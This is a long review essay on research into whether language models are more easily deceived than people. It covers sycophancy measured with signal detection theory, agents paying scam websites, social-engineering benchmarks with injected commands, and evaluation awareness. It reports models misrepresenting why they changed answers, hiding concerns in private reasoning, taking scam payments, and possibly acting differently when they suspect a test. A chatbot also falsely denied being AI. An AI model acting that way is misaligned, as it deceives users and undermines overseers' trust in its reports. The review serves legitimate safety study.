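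### Why people presume honesty

People accept false stories partly because most people are honest most of the time, so believing others is usually the right policy. Under truth-default theory, developed by the communication researcher Timothy Levine, listeners presume honesty unless something makes them suspicious. Disrupting this presumption takes a strong trigger, such as an inconsistency, a hidden goal or a warning from a third party, according to the summary of the theory in *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025).

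People are bad at spotting lies, even when they try. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) pooled the results of about 200 reports. People correctly classed 61% of true statements and 47% of lies. Their average accuracy was 54%, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Police officers and other professionals did little better than other people.

When people detect lies this poorly, acting on suspicion means disbelieving many honest people. Suppose that 95 of every 100 customers who tell a story of hardship are telling the truth. A clerk who believes all of them is wrong five times. A clerk who follows her hunches, with the accuracy of the people in Bond and DePaulo's analysis, catches two of the five liars but disbelieves 37 honest customers. The same arithmetic applies to a shop's agent, so presuming honesty may be a sensible policy, provided that a false story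 alone is not enough to get the money.

Schneier and Raghavan count people's instinct for tone and motive as a defence, but these results weaken that part of their argument, because instinct barely helps people tell a liar from an honest stranger. A rule requiring a receipt protects the shop without anyone having to judge the customer's honesty.

Laboratory experiments leave out much of what people normally use to detect lies. In most of these experiments, the judges see or hear a short statement from a stranger and cannot check it. *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* reports that accuracy can reach about 70% when interviewers plan their questions around the evidence or score a statement against set criteria. A clerk at a counter can ask questions too, though she probably hasn't been trained to do so.

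### A week of friendly messages

Romance scammers have a long time to deceive someone who presumes they are honest. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) interviewed 145 people who had worked inside such operations in Southeast Asia, most of them trafficked into the job. The workers befriend a target by text over weeks or months, then pass the target to senior staff, who steer them to a fake investment site. The site shows early gains and often lets victims withdraw some real money, so those who test the story this way get what looks like evidence that it is true.

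The workers also choose their victims. They drop people who reply rarely, have little money or keep raising doubts. The huge losses in these scams therefore come from people the scammers picked because they were easy to deceive, so the losses are weak evidence of how an average person would respond.

Gressel and colleagues then tested whether a language model could befriend people the way scammers do. Participants thought they were in a study of online relationships. Each exchanged WhatsApp messages with two partners for seven days, for at least 15 minutes a day with each. One partner was a university employee with six hours of training in the scammers' methods. The other was an agent that used Claude 3.7 Sonnet for conversation and GPT-4o for background tasks. It split long replies into shorter messages, added typing errors and waited before answering. On the last day, each partner asked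 the participant to install a harmless app.

Of the 22 people who finished, ten (46%) installed the app that the chatbot suggested and four (18%) installed the one that the human suggested. Participants also rated the chatbot as more trustworthy and sent it most of their messages. One participant suspected that their partner was using AI and asked, but believed the reply that he was typing between work projects. When the chatbot forgot someone's name, it apologized for being forgetful and the person accepted the apology.

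The gap between the two partners is less certain than it looks from the percentages. The human recommended a puzzle game and the chatbot recommended a productivity app, each with a different pretext, and some people may have preferred the productivity app. Ten of the 32 people who enrolled dropped out, and the human partners had less experience than a professional scammer would.

For comparing people with models, it matters more that the targets were all human. The experiment shows that people will trust a false identity for a week and that a model can maintain one, but not whether a model in the participants' place would have installed the app. More than half of the participants declined even the chatbot's request, despite the week of friendly attention.

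### Psychological myths

*Humans are more gullible than LLMs in believing common psychological myths* (Koopman and Zuccon, 2025) tested four models by asking whether each of 50 popular but false claims was true, such as that people use only 10% of their brains. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 4 accepted 8% of the myths, Llama 3.3 70B 22% and GPT-4o 24%. The human acceptance rates used for comparison, 51% and 63%, came from an earlier study of psychology students. In another study, 829 people believed 43% of the myths.

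The test mostly measures knowledge, although the title refers to gullibility. Nobody tried to persuade the models or the students of anything. The models have probably read a lot of text debunking these myths, and the students may never have come across it.

In another condition, which came closer to persuasion, Koopman and Zuccon had a model write a short passage arguing that each myth was true, then gave the passage to the models along with the question. Llama 3.3's acceptance rose from 22% to 65%, Gemini's from 8% to 51% and GPT-4o's from 24% to 41%, while Llama 4's was only 4%. Those first three models did about as badly with the passage as people had done without one.

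This shows that being able to state a fact correctly gives a model limited protection against a text that contradicts it. A shop's agent may state the refund policy correctly and still abandon it when a customer argues fluently for an exception. The result does not show that models are easier to persuade than people, because no people read the passages. The prompt also asked the models to answer using the information provided, which may explain some of the wrong answers.

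### Judging who is lying

Some studies have asked models to judge whether somebody is telling the truth, as Levine's participants do. In *Generative AI Are More Truth-Biased Than Humans*, Markowitz and Hancock (2024) collected nearly 1,000 such judgements from people and from models. People judged 59 to 64% of the messages to be true, depending on the wording of the question, and the models judged 67 to 99% to be true. This tendency to judge messages true whether or not they are is called truth bias. Neither group was very accurate, and people were right only 50 to 53% of the time.

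The 99% came from GPT-3.5, a model from 2022. It labeled almost every message true, and was right about half the time because about half of them were true. Telling it that half the messages were deceptive lowered the proportion it labeled true to 67% and raised its accuracy to 61%. Much of its bias therefore came from a starting assumption, which one sentence in the prompt could change, rather than from a complete inability to tell true messages from false ones.

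Later models vary too much to support a general claim. In *Reasoning Isn't Enough*, Barkett, Long and Thakur (2025) gave eight models 200 hotel reviews, half of them fake. In the main comparison, three models that reason before answering judged an average of 59% of the reviews to be true, compared with 71% for three models that don't. Individual models ranged from 45% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 91% for GPT-4.1.

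Barkett and colleagues conclude that truth bias is still higher in reasoning models than in people. But the reasoning models' average of 59% is at the bottom of the range that Markowitz and Hancock found for people. Two of the three models scored below 59%, and the third, DeepSeek's R1, raised the average with 79%. R1's result also counts against Barkett and colleagues' suggestion that reasoning interrupts the habit of belief, because DeepSeek's V3, which does not reason before answering, judged only 55% of the reviews to be true.

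OpenAI's o3 did best, classifying 74.5% of the reviews correctly when the prompt raised the possibility of deception. People average 54% in lie-detection experiments, but Barkett and colleagues did not test people on these reviews, and fake reviews may contain clues that spoken lies do not. The reviews had also been public since 2011, so the models may have seen some of them in training.

A model can also be biased towards disbelief. Markowitz and Levine (2025), in *The (in)efficacy of AI personas in deception detection experiments*, had Gemini 1.5 Flash judge recordings of people in 12 studies. Higley (2025) reports in *Can AI tell when someone's lying?* that in one of these studies the model correctly identified 85.8% of the lies but only 19.5% of the truths, because it judged most speakers to be lying. The same model leaned towards belief when people talked about their friends. Across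 the studies, it was generally much less accurate than people.

The wording of the prompt can also shift the bias. *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?* (2025) reports that models tended to believe statements when the prompt was simple, but that asking smaller models to reason step by step made them call more statements deceptive. *Theory-Guided Deception Detection* (2026) tested models given material on different theories of lying. Material on truth-default theory made the models more trusting, while material on a theory about whether details can be verified made them more suspicious on four of five sets of messages. An operator can apparently make a model more suspicious with a few lines of text, but this does not necessarily make it better at spotting liars.

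### Three different abilities

These findings are compatible because they concern different aspects of gullibility. Koopman and Zuccon mainly tested what models know, and the lie-detection studies tested whether models can judge honesty. The shop cases also depended on whether models could refuse a bad request from someone whose story might be true.

An agent can believe a false story without acting on it. When the kettle customer says she has lost her job, the agent can refuse her correctly without working out whether she is lying, because the shop's policy makes no exception for hardship. An agent can also suspect she is lying and still pay her, just as the newsroom agents went along with minutes they had recognised as forged.

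When a customer claims to be the regional manager, it matters whether the claim is true. Accuracy of 54%, or even the 74.5% that o3 reached on hotel reviews, is too low for a clerk or a model to rely on whether the customer sounds honest, so they need to check. In He and colleagues' simulation, every model verified less than a third of the points it had reason to check, and Hofling's nurses did not check either.

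People and models may also be vulnerable to different stories. Schneier and Raghavan say that con artists often need to build up a false context slowly, as in the romance scams. Hofling's caller, however, needed only a few minutes. Except for the dose and the fact that it came by telephone, his order looked like ordinary ward business, and the vacation-policy email looked like ordinary office business. People seem to fall quickly for false requests that look routine, but to need much longer persuasion before they hand over their savings.

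Claudius, by contrast, fell for stories that most shop assistants would probably have found odd enough to check with somebody, such as the invented disclosure rule. Boots warns that a disguise that works on people may not work on an AI agent, and the reverse is probably true too.

### Has anyone shown a gullibility gap?

There is too little evidence to support the broad claim that current models are "far more gullible than people." Models accepted fewer myths than people, and o3 was better at telling fake reviews from real ones than people usually are at telling lies from the truth. Models from 2022 and 2023 were more inclined than people to judge messages true, but some later models were more inclined to do so and others less. None of these studies tried the same pretext on human staff and on models and compared how often each granted the request.

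A narrower claim is still plausible: some models accept crude, irrelevant pretexts that almost no employee would. The best support comes from the office and newsroom shops, where several of the stories would have been bad reasons even if true. But we are only guessing what an employee would have done, and Milgram's psychiatrists show that such guesses can be wrong. The cases also involve only a few models, and people were trying hard to make them fail.

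Models may be easier to exploit than people even if the success rates turn out to be equal, because a fraudster can keep trying the same agent. If one shop clerk in five would accept her story, she has to find that clerk, and romance scammers spend much of their effort on this kind of search. The chance to retry makes the agent a greater risk to the shop, but not more gullible in any single conversation.

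He and colleagues have already built much of what a direct test would need. They based their tasks on documented frauds against people, and their software records whether money moves. Volunteers could take the agent's place, with the same messages and simulated apps, although they would be spending pretend money and might expect a trick. A company could avoid both problems by trying the same false stories on its own staff and support agent, without telling the staff when. Many companies already pay testers to phone their call centres with invented emergencies, so they would only need to have those testers type the same stories to the agent.

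## Does the model believe the story or only give way?

A test like that would count refunds but not show why the agent paid them. Suppose the shop's agent refunds the kettle after a customer says she is the regional manager. The agent may have believed her. It may have had good grounds to doubt her but paid because she insisted. Or it may have treated the exchange as fiction or a test, in which case she did not deceive it.

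If models fall for these stories because they lack context, they should be bad at telling true stories from false ones, and better information should help. If they fall for them because training has made them eager to please, they could judge stories well and still give way under very little pressure. The parahuman view fits either result, because people sometimes believe a liar and sometimes obey one they doubt.

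Nobody can observe a model's beliefs, so researchers check whether the model treats true and false claims differently, whether it judges them correctly when asked directly, and whether its activations differ between them.

### Judgement and willingness

Let H be the share of conversations in which an agent concedes when the user is right, and F the share in which it concedes when the user is wrong. In the shop, H covers customers who are owed a refund and F covers those who are not. Signal detection theory, a standard method for studying decisions made under uncertainty, combines these rates into two measures:

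d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z turns a percentage into a position on a bell curve, so z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. Discrimination, d′, measures how much more readily the agent concedes to a user who is right than to one who is wrong. It is zero if the agent concedes equally often to both. Readiness to concede, c, measures how easily the agent concedes regardless of who is right. It is negative if the agent concedes easily and positive if it is reluctant.

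*Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) applies the two measures to decisions about when a model should act. It explains the formulas by supposing that each case gives the agent some amount of evidence, and that the agent acts when the evidence passes a threshold. In the kettle example, the evidence that a refund is due varies between conversations but tends to be stronger when the customer is owed one. The measure d′ is the distance between the average evidence when a refund is owed and the average when it isn't, in units of the spread, and c is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between those averages.

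Here are three invented agents.

| Agent | H | F | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 80% | 60% | 0.59 | −0.55 |
| Y | 40% | 20% | 0.59 | +0.55 |
| Z | 90% | 10% | 2.56 | 0 |

For X, z(80%) is 0.84 and z(60%) is 0.25. The difference is 0.59, and half the sum with its sign reversed is −0.55.

If 90 honest customers and 10 liars ask for refunds, model X pays 72 of the honest customers and 6 of the liars. Model Y pays only 2 of the liars, but it also refuses 54 customers who are owed refunds. Y is no better than X at telling truth from falsehood. It looks much less gullible because it has a higher threshold for paying anyone, and a shop could turn X into Y by raising X's threshold. Model Z pays 81 honest customers and 1 liar, a result that neither X nor Y could reach at any threshold.

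Subtracting F from H would also have shown that X and Y are equally discerning, since the gap is 20 points for both. But subtraction misleads near the ends of the scale. A gap between 50% and 70% gives a d′ of 0.52, while a gap between 1% and 21% gives 1.52, because an agent that almost never concedes to liars must be separating the two groups much better. At exactly 0% or 100%, z is infinite, so researchers usually add half a case to the concessions and one to the total, as *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) does when it applies the same measures to refusals.

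### Seven models under pressure

Basta and colleagues used d′ and c to compare OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6 Luna Pro, DeepSeek-V3.2 with its reasoning switched off, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, and three sizes of Mistral's Ministral 3. In their first study, they asked each model about 1,860 exam questions, in subjects from law to mathematics, and kept those it answered the same way four times. This left up to 150 questions the model got right and 150 it got wrong. A scripted user then pushed the model towards a wrong answer on the first set and towards the right answer on the second, using the same statements for both. The study included about 23,000 conversations.

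The user simply disagreed, claimed expertise, repeated the answer up to five times, or cited a textbook without reporting its contents. The textbook was real when the user was right and invented when the user was wrong, and the model could not open it in either case. Each table cell gives d′ followed by c.

| Model | Disagreement | Claimed expertise | Repetition | Cited textbook |
|---|---|---|---|---|
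| GPT-6 Luna Pro | 1.63, +1.08 | 1.72, +0.73 | 1.72, −0.07 | 1.58, +0.28 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 1.64, +0.92 | 1.75, +0.60 | 1.61, −0.13 | 1.50, +0.32 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.68, −0.47 | 0.48, −1.15 | 0.25, −1.55 | −0.45, −1.66 |
| Ministral 3 14B | 0.89, −0.51 | 0.62, −0.97 | 0.87, −0.93 | 0.32, −0.93 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.85, −0.56 | 0.75, −0.78 | 0.84, −0.92 | 0.44, −1.08 |
| Ministral 3 3B | 0.62, −0.95 | 0.84, −0.72 | 0.39, −1.01 | 0.43, −0.85 |

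Llama is missing because it gave way almost every time, whether the user was right or wrong, so its responses varied too little to estimate either measure. Of the others, only the GPT-6 models distinguished well between users who were right and users who were wrong. DeepSeek and the Ministral models gave way easily and almost regardless of who was right.

Repeated pushback from the user made GPT-6 Luna Pro readier to concede but barely changed its discrimination, so the two measures are worth separating. The model gave up about 3% of its correct answers when the user merely disagreed, and 21% when the user kept repeating the wrong answer. That increase alone makes it look seven times as gullible, but repetition also raised the share of its errors that it corrected, from about 40% to 83%.

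Citing a textbook made five of the seven models more likely to concede than plain disagreement did, although a careful listener would give no extra weight to a book it cannot open. The citation also made four of them (DeepSeek and the three Ministral models) worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. DeepSeek accepted 97% of the wrong answers that came with an invented textbook and 93% of the right ones that came with a real textbook. The difference may be chance, but the real textbooks clearly did not help DeepSeek recognize right answers.

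Only Ministral 14B clearly conceded more often when the wording was stronger, and the GPT-6 models conceded less often. Human raters had scored how much pressure each statement applied, giving "I work in this field" a lower score than a claim to be a leading authority on the subject. In nearly every comparison, the first challenge was the most likely to succeed.

These results don't fit the idea that models give way only because they lack context. A model facing an exam question can rework the problem, so it needs no manager to phone. When the user only asked DeepSeek to double-check, it kept all its correct answers and changed 12% of its wrong ones. That suggests that it had some ability to tell the two apart and stopped using it once someone named an answer. (The comparison is loose, because a request to double-check gives the model no particular answer to adopt.)

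*Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* similarly reports that authority made models switch answers more often, whether their first answer was right or wrong. Letting models reason before answering helped them keep correct answers more than wrong ones, as one would expect if reasoning helped them tell the two apart.

The questions a model gets right differ from those it gets wrong and may be easier to defend, which could affect d′. Basta and colleagues used only questions on which the model's answer was stable, so the results may not hold where the model is unsure. Models asked for clarification in 17% of conversations, and the scripted user never replied to these requests.

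### When proof is available

If an honest customer and a liar send the same words and have similar records, even a very capable agent cannot tell them apart, so its d′ will be zero. Without outside evidence, it can stop more liars only by refusing more honest customers.

Basta and colleagues provided that evidence in their second study, the customer-support task, in which a user asked the models to change the email address on an account. The policy allowed the change only if a system message showed that the user had entered a valid code. The user then claimed authority, cited a source, said that others agreed, or kept repeating the request. The study included 10,080 conversations.

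DeepSeek, Llama, Ministral 14B and both GPT-6 models never broke the policy. They also made the change for at least 98% of verified users, so they were not refusing everyone. By the same formula, those rates give a d′ above 5. Like Llama, DeepSeek protected accounts but abandoned correct answers.

This supports the missing-context explanation for those five models, but Ministral 3B had the same information and sometimes ignored it. The system message stated that the user had not passed verification, yet the model changed the address in 36% of conversations when the user claimed authority, compared with at most 5% under any other kind of pressure.

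Ministral 8B changed the address without verification in only 1.3% of conversations, but it refused half of the verified users and told another fifth that it had made the change when it had not called the tool. Counting only successful attacks would make the model look safe and miss both failures.

### Agents that name the risk and pay

Asking an agent directly whether a site is legitimate can also show whether it recognises a fraud. In *ScamWorld*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) rebuilt 363 fraudulent websites that people had reported and had agents running on six recent models use them for ordinary errands, such as booking a rental. The agents made the payment or handed over the data on 11 to 35% of the scam sites, depending on the model. In a separate run, the researchers asked the same models whether each site was legitimate. The models identified 97% of the scams, including 95% of those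 that had previously deceived them.

The question itself may have prompted the suspicion, so these figures do not prove that the agents recognised the fraud while they were paying. But the models wrongly accused at most 9% of the legitimate sites the researchers built for comparison, so they weren't simply calling everything a scam.

The records of the errands are more direct evidence. In 220 of the 492 runs in which an agent fell for a scam, it mentioned a specific risk before it acted. One agent questioned a $150 deposit to a private owner, which according to the site would not count towards the rent, and then paid it. Another noted that it had to pay 200 roubles to withdraw a 100-rouble bonus, and went ahead. That payment would have been a bad deal even on an honest site, so the agent hardly needed to recognise the scam to refuse.

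When agents voiced a concern and paid anyway, they usually cited the user's request as their reason. Some treated a spending limit as approval for any fee below it. If these were their real reasons, the agents paid the fraudster because they were trying to please their own user. On 105 tasks, agents running on different models raised the same main concern but made opposite decisions, which suggests that the models differed more in their willingness to go ahead despite a concern than in their judgement.

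That willingness also depended on what the agents would have to give the site. After raising a concern, the agents went ahead in 328 of 1,433 runs that involved a payment, but in only 3 of 360 that involved passwords, card details or access to a cryptocurrency wallet. Wu and colleagues do not establish the cause. Developers may have trained the models specifically to guard credentials, much as they train them to refuse dangerous requests.

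*I Do Intend to Deliver* (2026) had models act as sellers in a marketplace scam that collects a fee in advance. When the models went along with the role, the buyer paid in 48% of the conversations in which the seller had recognised the scam and in 85% of those in which its reasoning showed no sign of recognition. Recognition reduced the harm but did not prevent it. In 133 conversations the seller recognised the scam and still took the money, and in 130 of these the recognition appeared only in its private reasoning. In one conversation, Anthropic's Sonnet decided that the arrangement was legitimate because it did intend to deliver the item.

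### What written reasoning can show

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they reply, but this may not be a reliable record of what they believed. The remarks about buttering up that Meincke and colleagues found are good evidence that a model could recognise the flattery, but a model can write such a remark and then either comply or refuse.

If an agent doesn't mention a concern, that is even weaker evidence that it believed the story. In 164 of the 220 runs in which an agent raised a risk and still proceeded, Wu and colleagues found the concern in its reasoning but in none of the messages it wrote alongside its actions. Anyone who saw only those messages would have concluded that the agent suspected nothing. In other cases, a concern may have affected the model's computation without appearing in any text.

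Models can also give a false account of why they changed an answer. After each quiz conversation, Basta and colleagues asked the model whether the user's message had changed its answer. Most models usually said yes. But when Ministral 8B abandoned a correct answer after the user offered only disagreement, a claim of expertise or repetition, it denied the user's influence 30.5% of the time, and Ministral 14B did so 16.4% of the time. If a model says in these cases that it found a mistake in its own work, that explanation is false, because the original answer was right.

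The denial figures are rough. Human coders agreed only moderately about what counted as a denial, and some models took "my previous message" to mean the request to restate their answer. That misunderstanding accounts for most of Llama's denials but almost none of the Ministral models'.

In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026), researchers planted a decision in a model's reasoning. In two examples, the decision was to leave a particular man off a list. The model treated the decision as its own and planned to present the result to the user as an ordinary selection. Written reasoning can therefore influence what a model does, but the model's explanation to the user may still be false.

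A model's written reasoning may leave out influences on its answer or include ones that had no effect. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026), a study of models that handle images as well as text, therefore scores the reasoning and the answer separately. An answer that moves from the truth towards the user's mistake counts as sycophantic even if the reasoning before it looks sound.

### Signals inside the network

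Researchers can examine a model's activations instead of relying on its written account. They first have to rule out ignorance, because a model that agrees that Sydney is the capital of Australia is giving way only if it knew the right answer. *Disentangling Robustness and Sycophancy in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) uses the term "true sycophancy" only for cases where a model answers correctly without pressure and abandons that answer under pressure. For the same reason, *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) trains its sycophancy detectors only on facts that a model judges correctly.

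Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, looked for a signal of falsehood in the attention heads of twelve open-weight models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. Attention heads are the components that carry information from one part of a text to another. Pandey compared their activity when the model read a plain true or false statement with their activity when a user expressed a right or wrong opinion about a trivia question. Largely the same heads responded most strongly to the error in both cases. The overlap between the top heads ranged from 40 to 87%, with a median of 67%.

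To test what these heads do, Pandey switched them off in Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model. The model then agreed with users' false beliefs 81% of the time, up from 28%, but its accuracy in judging plain statements barely changed, from 69% to 70%. The heads helped this model resist agreeing with mistaken users, but were not needed to judge whether statements were true. Pandey concludes that when such models agree with a falsehood, they detect the error and agree anyway.

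The evidence for that conclusion is less complete than the title suggests. Pandey averaged the signal over 200 pairs of prompts, so it may not have been present in every reply where the model gave way. In the largest models, switching off the shared heads did not have the same clear effect, though other interventions on them did. Pandey uses "lying" only to mean a measurable difference between true and false statements, and does not claim that the models intend anything.

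Versions 3.1 and 3.3 of Meta's Llama 70B model share their original weights but differ in post-training. Agreement with false beliefs fell from 39% in version 3.1 to 3.5% in version 3.3, while the set of shared heads stayed much the same. Interfering with the signal had a larger effect on the newer version. If these measurements are right, the later training changed how often the model gave way far more than it changed what the model could detect.

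However, Llama 3.3 70B also gave up nearly all its correct answers in the tests by Basta and colleagues. Pandey's users stated their opinion in the same message as the question, whereas Basta's objected after the model had answered. Yao and colleagues also found that post-trained models have much more trouble resisting an objection to an answer they have already given. Llama's score of 3.5% in Pandey's test is therefore weak evidence of how it responds to such objections.

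Other work supports the idea that detecting a problem is separate from acting on it. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) reports that models represent whether a request is harmful separately from whether they will refuse it. *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026) finds that the attention heads most involved in dropping a correct answer attend to the user's disagreement. This is consistent with the objection itself causing the model to change its answer.

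A model's activations can also reveal yielding that isn't visible in its written reasoning, though not in every model. *Sycophantic Anchors* (2026) compared probes that use a model's activations with classifiers that use only its text. For a reasoning model based on Llama, the probes detected sycophancy about 15 percentage points more accurately. They had no such advantage for a Falcon model, so its sycophancy may have been mostly visible in the text.

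Probes can mislead too, because an honest "yes, you're right" looks just like a sycophantic one. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that a probe which has only learned to recognise agreement will misclassify the honest answer as sycophantic. The study therefore included genuine agreement among its training examples.

All this work on falsehood signals uses facts that a model could have learned in training. Training can't tell a model whether a particular customer is the regional manager, so its activations could at most show that it rates the claim as unlikely. Nobody seems to have looked for that signal in a model that was about to issue a refund.

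### Fiction and suspected tests

In the Wharton scene with the student's sister, the model may have played along with a fiction instead of believing a lie, and the same may have happened in *I Do Intend to Deliver*. There, Kimi and DeepSeek considered in their reasoning whether the sale was a scam and treated the fictional setting as permission to continue. An agent that thinks it is playing a part may give away imaginary money that it would protect in a real shop, so tests built on fiction could make models look more gullible than they are.

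A model that suspects a test might instead be more careful than usual, so the test may understate how often it misbehaves. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) cites an Anthropic experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 in which researchers suppressed the model's tendency to say that it was being tested. In some cases, this made the model more likely to misbehave.

Models rarely mention suspecting that a prompt is a test. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, probed six open-weight models for an internal difference between test questions and real users' messages. Given one prompt of each kind, the best probe for each model identified the test more than 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Yet when the models answered 1,000 prompts from a test of honesty, at least 93.9% of each model's replies contained no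 hint that it suspected a test. The prompts that the probe rated most test-like were hardly more likely to produce such a hint.

These results don't mean that the models privately knew they were being tested, because benchmark questions are written differently from everyday chat and a probe may partly pick up the style. But when Heidari and colleagues pushed the activations of several models towards the "test" side, the models more often mentioned being tested, so the internal difference is somewhat connected to what they write.

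The evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they suspect a test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reviews studies in which strengthening or weakening this suspicion changed how safely models acted, in different directions for different models. In another study it cites, adding or removing remarks about being tested had at most small effects on the answers of open-weight reasoning models.

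Wu and colleagues told three of their agents that the payments were real and irreversible. If the agents had been paying because they thought the websites were a game, this should have made them much more careful. It lowered the rate at which they fell for the scams by only one percentage point. An agent that already suspected a test might not have believed what it was told, but the result makes it less likely that these agents paid because they thought the money was imaginary.

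## Are newer models harder to deceive than older ones?

Wu and colleagues found that recent models, when asked, could nearly always tell whether a website was a scam, but agents running on those models still paid some of the fraudsters. A model may therefore get better at spotting lies without becoming much harder to cheat, and it is not clear that greater capability should help.

A model that reasons better should notice more of the flaws in a story. It might see that a regional manager would hardly need the customer chat to approve an $80 refund, or that the same customer claimed a different job ten messages earlier. But a story can only persuade a system that understands it. A program that just searches messages for keywords isn't swayed by overdue rent, while a model that understands what eviction would do to the customer can weigh that harm against the thirty-day rule.

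*Can You Trick the Grader?* (2025) summarizes 2024 research on persuasion as suggesting that stronger models were easier to influence because they understood persuasive text better. The 2025 study had models grade written answers and tested whether persuasive remarks in an answer raised its grade. GPT-4o was swayed more than the smaller GPT-4o mini, and Llama 3.1 70B more often than the 8B version. But Llama 3.2 1B and GPT-3.5, two of the weakest models, were also highly susceptible, so susceptibility did not rise steadily with size.

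*DECEPTICON* (2025) found a clearer trend with dark patterns, which are web designs that trick visitors into choices they would not otherwise make. Among four sizes of Qwen-2.5 VL, from 3 to 72 billion parameters, the larger versions fell for the tricks more often. Models that reasoned for longer also focused more on the misleading information. In one example, a model took a sale price as evidence that an air fryer was the best choice.

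A weak agent may also avoid overpaying because it cannot complete a purchase, so more capable models could seem easier to deceive partly because they are better at shopping. *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) reports a similar pattern in a simulated market where some sellers tried to manipulate the agents. Unlike an older related model, the small model Qwen3-4B made payments and was vulnerable to manipulation. The strongest models in that market mostly resisted, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed almost no response to any of the tactics.

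None of these experiments compares successive models from one developer. Models of the same age can differ in size and reasoning, but a newer model has usually also had different post-training, which its developer may have designed to counter earlier tricks. In Pandey's test, for example, later post-training seems to have made Llama 70B far less likely to agree with false beliefs. Finding out whether newer models are harder to deceive requires giving the same stories to successive models.

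### A con artist who can only send messages

SEA, the simulated world in which one model plays a con artist and another a personal agent, allows this kind of comparison. For SEA, He and colleagues wrote 320 tasks, half in Chinese and half in English, with different apps, characters and customs for each language. They consulted anti-fraud specialists on the design. Each language has five scenarios in each of eight areas of life, such as payments, travel and work, and each scenario comes in four levels of difficulty.

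At the first level, the attacker knows almost nothing about the user. It might claim to be his mother, calling from a hospital, and the agent can expose the lie by phoning the real mother. At the second level, the attacker knows some names and family details. If the "mother" says the father's car insurance is overdue, the agent can still check the records and see that it is paid. At the third level, the attacker knows about recent medical results and money transfers, and the agent cannot reach the family. At the fourth level, accomplices answer the family's phones and confirm the story.

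The attacker can only send messages from outside. It cannot alter the system prompt or plant text in the agent's tool results, so money moves only if the agent decides to send it. The software records whether the attack succeeded, how much money the agent lost, and what share of the checkable claims the agent verified. Another model reads the conversation to find the turn at which the agent recognised the attack and refused from then on, and to count ungrounded action claims.

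The table shows results for six of the eleven models that He and colleagues tested. The third column shows results for the Chinese tasks with injected commands added to the attacker's messages.

| Model | Attack success, Chinese | Same, with injected commands | Attack success, English | Claims verified, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 | 16.9% | 42.5% | not tested | 13.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 18.1% | 68.8% | 43.1% | 9.5% |
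| Claude Opus 4.6 | 35.0% | 15.6% | 40.6% | 17.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 | 52.5% | 48.8% | 38.8% | 11.5% |
| DeepSeek-v4 | 75.0% | 82.5% | 72.5% | 31.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 84.3% | 86.2% | 90.0% | 9.9% |

The ordinary system prompt told every agent to check suspicious requests through an independent channel before acting, but every model verified fewer than 32% of the claims. DeepSeek-v4 verified the most and still fell for three quarters of the attacks. In one English conversation at the fourth level, it contacted all five available sources and, after the accomplices confirmed the emergency, sent $6,550 in six payments.

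Attacks succeeded much more often from the third level on. He et al. conclude that being able to reach the family is the main defence, which would fit the view that models lack context. But the attacker also knows far more about the user from the third level on, so comparing the levels cannot show whether attacks succeed more often because of that knowledge or because the family cannot be reached.

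GPT-6 and GPT-5.4 resisted deception best on the Chinese tasks, though they verified little. He and colleagues attribute GPT-6's result to general caution, and GPT-5.4's handling of legitimate requests fits the same explanation. They gave the older models 40 such requests in Chinese, from real contacts who would confirm them if asked. GPT-5.4 refused 18 and carried out only 11, while Qwen3-8B carried out all 40. Some of GPT-5.4's advantage over Qwen3-8B therefore comes from being less willing to pay anyone. GPT-6 was not given this test, so it is not known whether it is also reluctant to carry out legitimate requests.

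### GPT-5.4 and GPT-6

GPT-6 is the newer of the two OpenAI models, and both faced the same 160 Chinese tasks. GPT-6 fell for about 27 of them and GPT-5.4 for about 29. A difference of two tasks is well within chance. With samples of this size, the results are compatible with GPT-6 being about ten percentage points better at resisting these stories, and also with its being seven points worse. (This treats the two sets of results as independent. A comparison task by task could be more precise, but He and colleagues report only totals.)

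The totals would also change if the test were repeated, because the attacker improvises. When He and colleagues ran small groups of tasks three times, the success rate within a group typically varied by about seven percentage points from run to run. The full set would vary less, but a difference of two tasks would still mean very little.

When injected commands were added, GPT-6 fell for the attack in about 68 tasks and GPT-5.4 in about 110, a difference far too large to be chance. On this evidence, OpenAI's newer model is much better at resisting injected commands but shows no detectable improvement at resisting social-engineering stories.

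Adding the commands eliminated 31 of the attacker's 56 successes against Claude Opus 4.6, probably because the commands revealed the deception. A message from a worried mother that never mentions safety rules lacks that clue.

Another model, GLM-5, showed the same gap within a single fraud. The attacker posed as the user's mother, writing in Chinese from a hospital, and GLM-5 sent her ¥500 for a scan and medicine, ¥1,500 for a deposit and ¥3,000 for a further test. She then sent a link to a page for connecting a payment account to the hospital's system. GLM-5 replied that it did not trust the link and that she should go to the counter, but added that the money was ready and she only had to say when she needed more.

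GLM-5 had evidently learned to treat links in messages as dangerous, but not to distrust the person who sent one, even after it found her link suspicious. At that point, most people would start to wonder about the earlier payments.

Resisting stories and resisting technical attacks are partly separate abilities. The results for GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 show that a model can be good at one and poor at the other. But He and colleagues go too far in concluding that the two are independent, because the four models that fell most often for plain stories were also the four that fell most often once the attacker added commands.

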